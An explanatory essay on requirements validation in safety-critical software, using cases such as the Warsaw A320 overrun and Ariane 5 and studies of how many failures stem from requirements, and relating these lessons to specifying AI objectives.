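# Lessons from requirements validation in safety-critical software for specifying AI objectives

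## Verification, validation and the ways a specification can be wrong

Requirements validation means checking whether the system people have asked for is the system they need. It matters most for safety-critical software, which runs aircraft, spacecraft, cars and medical equipment and can kill people when it goes wrong. Such software can do exactly what its approved documents prescribe and still cause an accident because the documents were mistaken. AI developers have a related problem, since a system that does well on the objective they specify may still do something nobody wanted. Engineers have worked on the software problem for decades, and much of their vocabulary for it comes from the computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave.

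Jackson and Zave distinguish the machine, which the engineers will build and install, from the environment, which is the part of the world that the machine should change. A *requirement* states what must be true in the world once the machine is in use. A *specification* states what the machine must do, in terms of what it can sense and control. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson allows a specification to mention only the parts of the environment that the machine shares, and to constrain only those that the machine controls.

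Most requirements concern things that no machine can sense, so meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if certain claims about the world, or the people in it, are true. These claims are called *environment assumptions*. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, gives the example of a door lock. The requirement is that only authorised people enter a building. The lock can't sense whether someone is authorised, but it has a keypad, so the specification is that it opens when someone enters a valid password. The environment assumption is that authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That may be true in an office, but it is false in a care home where residents forget their passwords and share them, and there the same lock will let unauthorised people in even when it works perfectly.

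Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* sorts assumptions about the environment by how far anyone can rely on them. Some follow from laws of nature and will always hold. Others are hypotheses that usually hold, such as that nobody uses a car's handbrake below minus 50 degrees. A third group consists of expectations about people, such as that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator. The machine cannot enforce an expectation, so designers may have to write procedures for people to follow.

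### What a proof can establish

Zave and Jackson tied these ideas together in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". By Zave's own account, the two of them had felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had sorted out such basics. Their formula is short:

W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the environment assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so if everything on the left is true, R must be true as well. Van Lamsweerde's version also requires the statements on the left to be consistent. Contradictory premises entail every statement, so deriving R from them does not show that R is true.

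*Verification* checks that the system does what its specification says. *Validation* checks that the requirements and the specification are the right ones. Easterbrook also counts as verification the check that W and S together entail R, because logic can settle that question too if all three are written precisely enough. For him, validation means checking that the engineers have found and understood all the relevant requirements and facts about the environment. He calls these checks subjective by nature. They compare a document with the world, and competent people may disagree about what the world is like or what people need.

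So a passed test shows that the system met S in the cases that somebody tested. A proof can extend the result to all cases, and a further proof can establish the entailment. But an entailment is only an "if". When W is false, the proof remains valid and R can still fail. When R itself is wrong, the engineers have a guarantee of something they should not have wanted. (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, who teach the subject at the University of Waterloo, call the entailment the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023). The name is a little unlucky, since proving it validates nothing.)

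Different people may also be responsible for the two checks. *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014) reports the view of Martyn Thomas, founder of the British software company Praxis, that developers should supply independently checkable evidence that a system has its stated properties. He assigns the separate question of whether those properties are sufficient in the real world to the system's owner, operator or regulator. This second question is a large one. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, sees good reason to think that most failures of critical software have causes other than a program's departure from its formal specification.

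### The Warsaw accident

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board, a pilot and a passenger, died. Jackson used the accident in a 1995 book to show how a false assumption can undo a correct derivation, and teachers of requirements engineering have retold it since.

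The example concerns reverse thrust, in which the engines push against the aircraft's motion to slow it after landing. In flight it is extremely dangerous, so the control software has to lock it out until the aircraft is down. Easterbrook writes out Jackson's version of the logic in four statements, which come to this:

- **R:** Reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and at no other time.
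- **S:** The software enables reverse thrust if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- **W1:** The sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- **W2:** The wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

By S, reverse thrust is available exactly when there are pulses. By W1, there are pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and by W2, the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Together, these give R by substitution, and the reasoning is valid.

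W2 can fail on a wet runway, where a tyre can ride up on a film of water and slide without turning (aquaplaning). The aircraft is then moving on the runway while its wheels stand still. Because there are no pulses, the software keeps reverse thrust locked, which satisfies S but violates R. A tester could run every possible combination of sensor inputs through the software and never find the fault, because it lies in W2's assumption about how tyres behave on the runway.

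The real aircraft was more complicated, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to use the case as evidence. The A320's reversers did not depend on wheel pulses. They deployed only if the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were under compression, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The ground spoilers, panels on the wing that destroy lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels, needed either that same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both legs. The wheel brakes had a condition of their own, based on how fast the wheels were turning. For the reversers, then, the true specification and assumption were nearer to these:

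- **S:** Once the pilot has selected reverse thrust, the reversers deploy if and only if both main shock absorbers are under compression.
- **W:** Both main shock absorbers are under compression if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.

At Warsaw this W was false for nine seconds. The pilots had added about 20 knots to their approach speed because other crews had reported windshear (sudden changes in the wind), and they were banking slightly to the right against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and the left leg did not register contact until the 1,525-metre mark. Only then did the spoilers and reversers start to work. The wheel brakes started to work 13 seconds after touchdown, according to a synopsis by RVS, a research group at Bielefeld University.

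Water therefore contributed to the accident, but not in the way the textbooks describe. It affected the wheels, and therefore the brakes, and aquaplaning lengthened the roll once braking had begun. Speed, lift and a banked landing caused the nine-second delay before reverse thrust. Van Lamsweerde is suitably careful, writing only that the accident "might have resulted" from the assumption about turning wheels. Jackson's point still holds, because either way the software met its specification while a claim about the environment was false.

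A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the aircraft could have just stopped on the runway if braking had begun when the right leg touched down. Between the left leg's contact and the end of the runway, it slowed by about 1.9 metres per second squared. At that rate, it needed about 1,640 metres to stop but had only 1,275. With the same braking from the right leg's contact, it would have needed about 2,000 metres and had 2,030. The Polish investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions. The pilots had continued the landing too fast and too far down the runway, with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit, when they could still have climbed away and tried again. The investigators treated the braking logic, which the crew could not override, as a contributing factor. Warsaw therefore clearly illustrates a false W, but it is less clear that a better specification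 would have prevented the accident.

### Four kinds of requirements error

In a message that Ladkin and Sieker quote, Jackson treats the "pure software error" as a separate category, in which the programmer intended the right thing but the code fails to do it. Verification exists to catch these errors. A *requirements error* is a mistake in the statements the programmer worked from, and it can take four forms.

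A requirement can be missing. On the A320, crews had no way to release the lock on reverse thrust in an emergency. One might argue that they should have had one, or that they should not, since a crew that can override the lock on the ground can perhaps also override it in the air. Missing requirements are hard to find by inspection. Ladkin and Sieker conclude that reviewers can check a set of requirements for completeness only against some list of criteria, and that the list itself is a matter of choice. Jackson's "feature interaction" often involves a missing requirement too, because two functions each make sense alone but nobody has worked out what should happen when both apply.

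A requirement can also be present but wrong. In Jackson's example, a specification calls for one valve to open when the plant needed a different one opened, so the code opens the wrong valve even though it does what the programmer intended.

A requirement can also be distorted as it passes from one document to the next. Ladkin and Sieker retell a case from the computer scientist David Harel, who found three different rules for the same behaviour in separate parts of the requirements for a chemical plant. One told the system to message the operator whenever it signalled HOT. Another added the condition that the temperature be above 60 degrees. The third told it to display a message at maximum temperature unless no operator was on site, with a further exception below 60 degrees. Programmers who had read different pages would have built different alarms. Careful projects can have this problem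 too. When engineers working on an aircraft's flight guidance system turned their plain-language requirements into formal logic, they had to change nearly all of them. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin redrew the flight crew manual's account of the brakes as formal diagrams, which helped him identify ambiguities and gaps.

Finally, a sound requirement can rest on a false assumption, as at Warsaw. Van Lamsweerde's running example is an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. Air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the handbrake could release when the driver does not want to move.

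These kinds of error overlap. One engineer could call the handbrake fault a false assumption about engines, and another could call it a missing requirement for hot days. The boundary with coding errors is clearer, and it determines what counts as a *validated-but-wrong requirement*, which is a requirements error that passed review and approval and was then built as written. Missing requirements, wrong requirements and false assumptions all qualify once the responsible people have signed off the documents. A translation error qualifies only if they approved the garbled version. If they approved a correct specification and a programmer misread it, the failure is one of verification. An error that a reviewer catches before anyone builds the system does not qualify either. The Warsaw braking logic qualifies because the aircraft was serviceable, held a valid certificate of airworthiness and operated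 its brakes, spoilers and reversers as designed.

### Three ways of checking

Validation needs people who know the environment, as *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research on the subject, stresses. *Stakeholder review* draws on their knowledge directly by having the people who will use, operate or be affected by a system check its requirements. Reviewers must be able to read the requirements, so Praxis, which wrote requirements in a mathematical notation called Z, gave its clients' experts a few days' training in it.

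*Scenario analysis* means working through concrete situations to see whether the specified behaviour would be acceptable in each. Jackson gives the example of a zoo turnstile that takes two coins per visitor. A designer might expect a repeating order of coin, coin, pass and build the machine to accept only that order. The machine would then fail when a teacher with twenty children feeds in forty coins as fast as possible while the children go through.

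*Operational feedback* means using reports and data from real use to find and correct requirements errors. It can reveal assumptions that nobody knew they were making, but only once the system is in use, and at Warsaw the feedback came from an accident.

### What an AI objective consists of

AI safety researchers have adopted the engineers' distinction. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, describes validation as "did I build the right system?" and verification as "did I build the system right?". It lists specifying and validating the desired behaviour as one area of research and verifying the result as another, and a 2026 revision kept them separate. Even a formal proof that an AI system meets its specification would not show that the specification is right.

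To check whether a system is the right one, developers have to find R, S and W, which in AI are not always written down. An *AI objective* is whatever specifies what an AI system should aim at, and it may be a cost function, a set of reward signals or a written specification. If a school wants a program to teach arithmetic, R is that pupils can afterwards do the sums on their own, whichever form of objective the developers choose.

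A *cost function* is a formula that gives each outcome a number for how bad it is, and the system picks the action with the lowest expected total. The developers might assign one point to each mistake a pupil is likely to make in Friday's test, and a fraction of a point to each minute of lesson time. S is then the rule that the system sets the exercise with the lowest expected cost. W includes the model that predicts the mistakes and the claim that a pupil who does well on Friday can do the sums unaided. The weight of a minute relative to a mistake is a judgement about what matters, so it belongs with R and deserves the same scrutiny, even though it looks like a technical setting.

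*Reward signals* are scores that developers use in training to make some outputs more likely than others. Here the developers might ask pupils to rate explanations, and adjust a language model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Nobody has written S down, but the nearest thing to it is "produce explanations that pupils rate highly". W is the claim that pupils give high ratings to explanations that teach them something, which is false if they prefer explanations that give them the answer. Verification is also less clear-cut than it was for the A320, whose engineers could read the rule they had put in. Training makes some outputs more likely without installing a rule that anyone can read, so developers learn what the model does largely by testing it.

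A *written specification* is a document in ordinary language that states how an AI model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The tutor's version might contain the sentence "give a hint before giving the answer". That sentence is S, and W is the claim that a pupil who gets a hint will try again instead of giving up. If the document also states that pupils should learn to work unaided, it contains part of R. Of the three forms, this is the closest to a traditional requirements document, and parents and teachers could review it without any mathematics. Its weakness is imprecision. Easterbrook's claim that verification can be objective holds only for a specification that leaves nothing to interpretation, and "a hint" can be interpreted in many ways. Two testers could read the same reply and disagree about whether the model had complied, even before considering whether hints help pupils.

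## How many failures come from requirements: the studies and their critics

Jackson thinks most failures of critical software have causes other than a program departing from its specification, and several researchers have tried to work out how many come from requirements. The figures range from 8% to over 90%. This is partly because some people counted defects that testers caught before launch, while others counted anomalies in spacecraft already in flight, or accidents. People can also disagree about whether the same failure is a requirements problem, especially once they know how it ended.

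### Defects found in testing

Robyn Lutz, in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing Voyager and Galileo, NASA spacecraft for exploring the outer planets. Of these, 209 were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each one, she asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had caused it, and what flaw in the development process had made that mistake likely.

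About half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were functions that were present but did the wrong thing. The others were operations the programmers left out, wrong values in a condition or limit, and mismatches between the software and other parts of the spacecraft. Lutz traced most of the mismatches to poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. The main human mistake behind the rest of the faults was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Errors that posed no danger came more often from the design stage.

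Bad requirements may not have caused most of the dangerous faults, because people can misunderstand a good requirement too. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. In some of the others, the requirement may have been sound and the programmer may have misread it, which would make the failure one of verification. The same difficulty affects a later review described in NASA (2013), in which reviewers traced most of 130 root causes to poor understanding of "the requirements and design of a function or interface". That category excludes coding errors but does not separate requirements from design.

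Ten years after her first study, Lutz and Mikulski, a colleague at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), tried a method that makes some of these distinctions. For *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, they read 326 anomaly reports from the testing of the two Mars Exploration Rovers and 189 from seven spacecraft in flight. They took only the in-flight reports that the projects had rated most critical. Engineers file an anomaly report whenever a system surprises them, even if it later turns out to have behaved correctly. Lutz and Mikulski each classified every report separately, then settled their disagreements in discussion.

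They were looking for what they call requirements discovery, in which people learn of a requirement that nobody had identified or learn something new about an existing one. They found it in 65 of the 326 test reports (20%) and 25 of the 189 flight reports (13%). The cases fall into four groups:

| What people discovered, and what they did about it | Rover testing | Spacecraft in flight |
|---|---|---|
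| A missing requirement, which they added to the software | 35 | 11 |
| A missing requirement, which they met by changing an operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Their own misunderstanding, which they dealt with in the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Their own misunderstanding, after which they changed nothing | 22 | 4 |
| **Total** | **65** | **25** |

In the two groups of misunderstandings, the software behaved correctly but people misunderstood it. One tester sent commands to a component that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but the component carried them out when it restarted, as required. Operators of another spacecraft had to work with an instrument cover for which "deploy" meant close and "stow" meant open.

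Without the misunderstandings, 38 test reports (12%) and 18 flight reports (10%) remain. These percentages are hard to compare because the test sample covers every anomaly on one project, while the flight sample covers only the worst anomalies on seven.

### Anomalies in service

The 189 flight reports are the best evidence here about errors that got past testing. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined the 44 that led engineers to change the onboard software. The engineers corrected only the code in 15 cases and the design in nine. Another 11 cases needed new requirements. The other nine were a mixture, including faulty patches and cases that Lutz and Mikulski could not yet classify.

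Seven of the eleven new requirements dealt with rare events. On one spacecraft, two redundant units both failed, and the resulting messages overflowed their queue and forced a restart. On another, an unexpected cloud of debris interfered with the spacecraft's ability to determine its position. The remaining four requirements compensated for hardware problems. For example, a damaged solar panel would not deploy properly and nobody could replace it, so the operators gave the software a new task. It seems harsh to call this a requirements error, since the original requirements may have been reasonable for a spacecraft with a working panel.

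Lutz and Mikulski had not expected to find that existing requirements were rarely incorrect. All eleven changes added a requirement instead of correcting one. They suggest that testing had already removed most requirements defects. They are rather pessimistic about removing the rest, because the missing requirements involved subtle or unusual combinations of events, and they couldn't easily see how a better development process could readily have prevented the changes. They think more work on failure scenarios and more hazard analysis would help, but at considerable cost. Hazard analysis starts from the harms to be prevented and works back to the conditions and commands that could cause them.

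Records from other industries are less useful for this question. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) study of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software accounted for 242 of them (7.7%), and 192 of those came from defects introduced during maintenance. This is a good reason to be careful with updates, but the figures do not separate coding errors from bad requirements. Reporting is also incomplete. Of more than 1,000 device failures in an earlier survey by the US General Accounting Office, only 1% had been reported to the FDA.

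### Accidents and other serious incidents

In a 1995 analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) blamed 44% mainly on the specification. The analysis has become a standard citation for the importance of requirements, and HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats it unchanged. But 44% is only 15 incidents, so moving one to another category would change the share by three percentage points. Even if the 34 had been a random sample of all such incidents, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 29% to 61%.

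The sample also wasn't random, since HSE wanted to raise awareness and used case studies of obvious defects that people could have prevented. Johnson and Holloway's *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering* gives HSE's result as 40% for requirements, 26% for hardware failures, 17% for the way people used the system, 11% for software bugs and 6% for maintenance. All five percentages fit a total of 35 incidents, but no whole number of incidents out of 34 makes 40%. If the 26% is even roughly right, hardware failures make up a good part of the sample, so it can't give the share of *software* accidents that come from requirements.

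In "Computer-Related Accidental Death" (1994), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide had died in computer-related accidents by the end of 1992, give or take 1,000. He attributed about 3% of the deaths to software errors, about 4% to physical faults, and over 90% to problems in the interaction between people and computers. Because he counted deaths rather than accidents, one airliner crash has as much weight as hundreds of accidents that each kill one person, so the percentages can depend on how a few large accidents are classified.

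MacKenzie's 3% is sometimes useful as evidence against the idea that bugs cause most computer-related deaths, but it is not an estimate of deaths caused by requirements failures, which could be counted in the 90%. The National Research Council mentions several air accidents that investigators attributed to "mode confusion", in which the software worked as designed but not as the pilots expected. People might disagree about whether such an accident was due to human error or to a missing requirement about what the pilots needed to know.

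The most recent of these counts comes from Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* analyses 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting every credibly documented case they could find. Nine in ten involved aircraft, spacecraft, launch vehicles or missiles, and the others included medical devices and a Facebook outage. Seven of the 55 incidents killed people, and one other injured people. In the rest, operators lost a vehicle, had a close call, or suffered a delay or a service interruption.

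For each incident, Prokop asked whether adding some code could have prevented the problem. She answered yes for 22, or 40%, including Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. She also asked whether the problem belonged to conventional computer science or poor programming, such as a mistyped keyword or two processes interfering with each other's timing. Her abstract gives 16% for this category, but the body of her paper gives 18%, which matches the ten incidents marked in her table.

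One incident, an outage at Amazon Web Services, is in both categories, so 24 are in neither. According to the table, 11 of those 24 originated in the program's code or logic, six in stored data, six in commands from operators and one in sensor input. Some could well have resulted from a wrong requirement. Prokop did not investigate whether they had, because she was studying how software misbehaves and left the reasons for later work. In her view, one could argue that the software in all 55 incidents did exactly what its programmers had told it to do.

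### Leveson's claim

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, makes a much stronger claim than any of these counts could support. In a 1986 article that Johnson and Holloway quote, she wrote that "most accidents involving software are due to errors in the software requirements specification". She later claimed that virtually all software-related accidents stem from unsafe requirements.

Her reasoning starts from the difference between reliability and safety. Engineers who model software reliability usually define failure as departure from the specification. By that definition, a program that faithfully carries out a dangerous instruction has not failed. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, applies the same reasoning to safety standards that demand more rigorous development for more critical software. Extra rigour makes programmers more likely to implement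 the requirements correctly, but that doesn't help if the requirements are unsafe. The article says, more cautiously, that in "many, if not most" software-related accidents the software did what its designers had specified.

Part of the claim is true by definition. If software met its specification and its behaviour helped to cause an accident, then the specification allowed something unsafe. The claim also depends on how often the software in accidents had met its specification, which requires evidence, and Prokop's data fit poorly with "virtually all". She classes three of her seven fatal incidents as conventional programming errors. They include the Therac-25, a machine that gave cancer patients lethal doses of radiation in the 1980s, and the Patriot battery that failed to intercept a missile in 1991 because a rounding error had grown over time. Of the other four, two involved missing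 code and two involved neither.

Seven incidents is a tiny sample, and Leveson's defenders could reply that the Therac-25 should have had a requirement for an independent safeguard, so that no single bug could kill a patient. They may be right about the Therac-25, but if every fatal bug also counts as a missing requirement to guard against that bug, no accident could be evidence against the claim.

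Accident reports often don't contain enough information to determine whether a failure came from the requirements. Leveson herself found, in a paper on spacecraft accidents, that several investigations had implicated the software without examining how it was developed. Anyone who later classifies such an accident has to infer whether the programmers departed from a good specification or followed a bad one.

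### Hindsight

Johnson and Holloway, of the University of Glasgow and NASA's Langley Research Center, think that hindsight bias affects many studies of software accidents. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable than it was once one knows that it happened. After an accident, it is easy to write down a requirement that would have prevented it. The investigator then reasons that the engineers would have fixed the problem had they known about it, so they must have failed to capture the requirement. One can reason this way about almost any accident, including one that begins with a cracked component.

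The figure of over 90% seems to have spread with even less support. Johnson and Holloway take it from Ladkin, who wrote in 1998 that requirements errors cause over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems, "according to a JPL study that has become folklore". In the passage they quote, he does not identify the study. If he meant Lutz's paper on Voyager and Galileo, he was applying a study of errors caught in testing to failures in general, and the paper's main results do not include such a figure. Johnson and Holloway use the claim that requirements failures cause 90% of all accidents as an example of a sweeping generalisation. Ladkin was writing about the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5, which he called a requirements error but Prokop classes as a programming error.

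How failures are classified makes a large difference even in large sets of bug reports that involve no deaths. Otto Vinter studied more than 1,000 bug reports from seven projects and assigned 24% of them to requirements. Boris Beizer, whose work Vinter built on, assigned only 8% of more than 16,000 reports from projects funded by the US government. Johnson and Holloway attribute the gap to the categories, since Beizer used several dozen and Vinter used nine. They find it unlikely that the government was so much better at requirements.

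They did not reclassify either set of reports to test this explanation, so real differences between the projects may also have contributed. But Vinter's categories leave a lot of room for judgement. He filed another 25% of his reports under "functionality", and a function that does the wrong thing may result from a wrong requirement. Lutz and Mikulski report that, in a different sample of 200 defect reports on a product already on sale, Vinter and Søren Lauesen attributed about half to requirements.

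Johnson and Holloway's main example is a Boeing 717 whose right engine shut down shortly after takeoff from Launceston, Tasmania, in October 2002. An electronic controller with two redundant channels regulated the engine's fuel. When both channels failed, the controller cut the power to the fuel valve, which sprang shut. The crew landed safely on the other engine.

One of the channels had failed because of its memory. The designers had filled the unused parts with binary ones, some of these had turned into zeros, and the memory no longer passed its integrity check. The manufacturer later issued a software change that filled the space with zeros instead. There are at least three ways to classify this fault:

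- It was a requirements error, because the engineers had made a false assumption about how the memory would behave in service.
- It was a design error, because nobody should expect a requirements document to cover the contents of unused memory.
- It was a verification error, because an earlier requirement had already called for the system to withstand such changes, and the engineers had not checked the design against it.

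The choice matters less than it seems, because the engine would have kept running if the other channel had worked. That channel had cracked solder joints, which a better requirement for unused memory would not have prevented. The joints probably cracked because the circuit board and its resistors expanded by different amounts as they warmed up. Both channels had this weakness because they used the same type of resistor pack. About three weeks later, the left engine of the same aircraft also lost power, and inspectors found cracked joints on both channels of its controller.

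The manufacturer reattached the resistors and changed the software, while the airline and the regulator introduced regular checks of the fault codes. Nobody recommended a change in how engineers write requirements. Johnson and Holloway suggest that investigators may be missing a chance to prevent similar failures in future products, or that they may have accepted that perfect requirements are impossible and that making existing aircraft safe is a better use of their time.

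They examined only one incident in detail, and they assert but don't show that it is typical of a much larger class. They also agree that requirements problems contributed to the incident and are an important cause of software failures in general. Their argument gives good reason to distrust any precise percentage, but it doesn't show that the true percentage is low.

They also point out that researchers sometimes plant a fault in a system, show that their favourite technique can find it, and conclude that the technique would have prevented a particular accident. But those researchers already knew what they were looking for. The engineers on the original project would have had to choose the technique, apply it to the right part of the system and recognise the result as important, without knowing that an accident was coming.

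Prokop has similar doubts about her own 40%. She grants that one could count missing code as missing requirements and so blame the requirements phase for all 22 incidents. In her opinion, though, the requirements people write in practice are far less detailed than they would have to be to prevent many of these errors. Her example is the F-22 fighter's first overseas deployment in 2007, when the aircraft's computers crashed as it crossed the International Date Line. Someone could have written a requirement that calculations must allow for crossing the line, but an engineer who tried to anticipate everything of this kind would also need requirements for the poles, the equator, leap years and much else. Prokop suggests that testing the aircraft the way it would actually fly might have been a better way to find the error.

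She also judged that in nine of the 22 incidents with missing code, nobody could have discovered the problem beforehand with reasonable effort. The nine include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which she counts as one incident. She calls these judgements highly subjective. By her figures, better requirements work could reasonably have been expected to help in at most 13 of the 22 incidents, and perhaps in some of the 24 that fell into neither category.

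### Missing requirements and wrong ones

Requirements that pass validation can still be wrong, either because they leave something out or because they state something false. The difference matters when choosing how to check requirements, because reviewers can read a false statement and object to it, but to notice a gap they have to think of something that isn't on the page.

Evidence from systems in service mostly concerns omissions. In the 189 critical flight reports, Lutz and Mikulski found 18 missing requirements and hardly any incorrect ones. Prokop's largest category, missing code, is also an omission. Evidence from development is more mixed. Of the reports that Vinter blamed on requirements, only 19% concerned missing constraints (less than 5% of all his reports), while 48% were misunderstandings, usually disagreements about what a requirement meant, and 27% involved requirements that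 had changed. Several of HSE's 15 incidents may have involved specifications that were wrong rather than incomplete, but the 44% covers specification faults of any kind.

None of these figures is a rate for validated-but-wrong requirements. To calculate one, researchers would need to know what the documents said, who had approved them and whether the programmers had followed them, and the totals do not include that information. The software on the seven spacecraft had probably passed its reviews, because JPL launched it. If so, the 18 missing requirements would count as validated-but-wrong, except for the ones that became necessary only when hardware broke.

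False assumptions are probably more common than the counts suggest, because people often respond to one by adding a requirement. Lutz and Mikulski counted the debris case as a missing requirement, but one could equally say that the engineers had assumed nothing would get in the way.

Testing may also explain why so few plainly wrong requirements turn up in flight. If a requirement makes the software do something absurd in ordinary conditions, a tester will probably notice. Testing is much less likely to catch a false assumption that the testers share, because they will build it into their tests.

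## Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander: flaws that requirements reviews passed

The European Space Agency lost the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, and NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. Engineers had reviewed the software on both projects before launch. In each case, someone on the project had information that would have exposed the flaw, but the people checking the requirements did not have it in front of them.

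### Ariane 5's first flight

Ariane 5 flew normally for about half a minute after lift-off. Then its engine nozzles swung to their limit, and the rocket veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded. The European and French space agencies appointed an inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the accident to the conversion of a single number.

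The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement. Each had its own computer, and both ran the same software, with one unit active and the other on standby. The failure unfolded in four steps:

1. A routine in each unit calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It tried to convert this from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer. A signed 16-bit integer can't exceed 32,767, and the value was too large.
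2. The program had no code to deal with the resulting error. The specification required a unit to respond to any such error by reporting a failure, saving a record of it and shutting down its processor. The standby unit did this first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data in place of flight data. The main computer treated it as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
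4. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Aerodynamic forces pulled the boosters loose, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed.

The routine had no purpose in flight. It aligned the unit on the launch pad by finding which way was down and which way was north, and it assumed that the rocket was standing still. On earlier Arianes, engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. This let them restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but its developers kept it for "commonality" with Ariane 4, so the routine ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

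### What the Ariane partners agreed to

The developers had deliberately left the conversion unprotected. They wanted the unit's computer to use no more than 80% of its capacity, so they could not protect every variable. They analysed every operation that might cause an error of this kind, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They reasoned that the other three, including horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

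Project partners at several contractual levels approved this decision. They had the analysis of the seven variables, but Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check how the unprotected variables would behave. The source code did not directly refer to any justification, so an outside reviewer would have had to search a very large set of documents to find the assumption.

The assumption was true for Ariane 4, whose horizontal bias could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement R was that the units supply correct attitude data throughout the flight. The specification S included the unprotected conversion and the shutdown rule, and the assumption about the world W was that horizontal bias always fits into 16 bits. Reusing the software on Ariane 5 left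 S unchanged but made W false.

The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements and specification for the inertial unit. Lions gives no reason for this. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, a study of five losses, calls it a "very strange decision". Reviewers could compare the unit with its specification and find nothing wrong, because the specification contained no flight data to show that a 16-bit limit was too small. It also did not list the limits of the chosen design. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but never with a simulated Ariane 5 flight.

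Simulations of the whole flight could also have revealed the error. The project had planned to connect real inertial units to the simulator, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. It did so because the engineers considered the units fully qualified by their own tests, the simulator's signals were not precise enough, and they could not simulate failures with real equipment. Lions accepted that these arguments were technically valid, but thought it would have been better to sacrifice some precision and test the system as a whole. When engineers later ran the unit's software with the trajectory from the accident, they reproduced the failure.

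The shutdown rule came from experience with hardware. Switching off a component and using its backup makes sense when the component fails at random, but if the problem is a design error, the backup has it too. The supplier implemented the rule exactly as the specification required, so the rule is the clearest example in this case of a requirement that was validated but wrong.

All the major partners and some external experts took part in the project's reviews, which dealt with thousands of problems. Lions nevertheless calls the review process a "contributory factor". The reviewers had not fully analysed the limits of the alignment software, thought through what might happen if it ran in flight, or realised that the tests would not expose the problem. He recommended that future reviewers examine the substance of an argument instead of checking that someone had done a verification. Leveson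 reads this as a hint that some reviewers may have checked only that the work had been done, but the inquiry gives too little detail to tell. She also doubts that even careful reviewers could have found the error without the trajectory data.

### Requirements error or programming error?

Ladkin classifies the accident as a requirements error. The programmers had written the software for Ariane 4, where the variable would stay within a certain range. Nobody carried that condition over into Ariane 5's requirements, although other Ariane 5 requirements showed that the rocket would violate it. He thinks the remedy is to improve the requirements process, for example by testing the integrated system, not just each part against its own requirements.

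He was replying partly to Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer, who argued in *Put it in the contract* that the analysis of the variable had been correct for Ariane 4's trajectory. They called the failure a reuse specification error and wanted each software module to state the conditions under which it works. Ladkin objects that this is a remedy for design errors, though they had already ruled out a design error. But he agrees with their basic point, and thinks the programming language, Ada, contributed to the failure. A language could force programmers to state explicitly when they leave an error unhandled, which would alert safety examiners, though he admits the examiners might still skim over it.

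Prokop classes the Ariane 5 failure as a programming error and describes it as an unprotected overflow. Her classification is compatible with Ladkin's, because hers is based on what the program did wrong and his on why the programmers' assumption no longer held.

Prokop's "no" to her question about missing code is harder to explain, since a range check like those on the other four variables would surely have averted the problem. Perhaps she reasoned that the faulty conversion was already there and that the developers had considered a check and rejected it. Changing this answer would raise her total for missing code only from 40% to 42%. But Ariane 5 is among the best-documented software failures, and less familiar ones are unlikely to be easier to classify.

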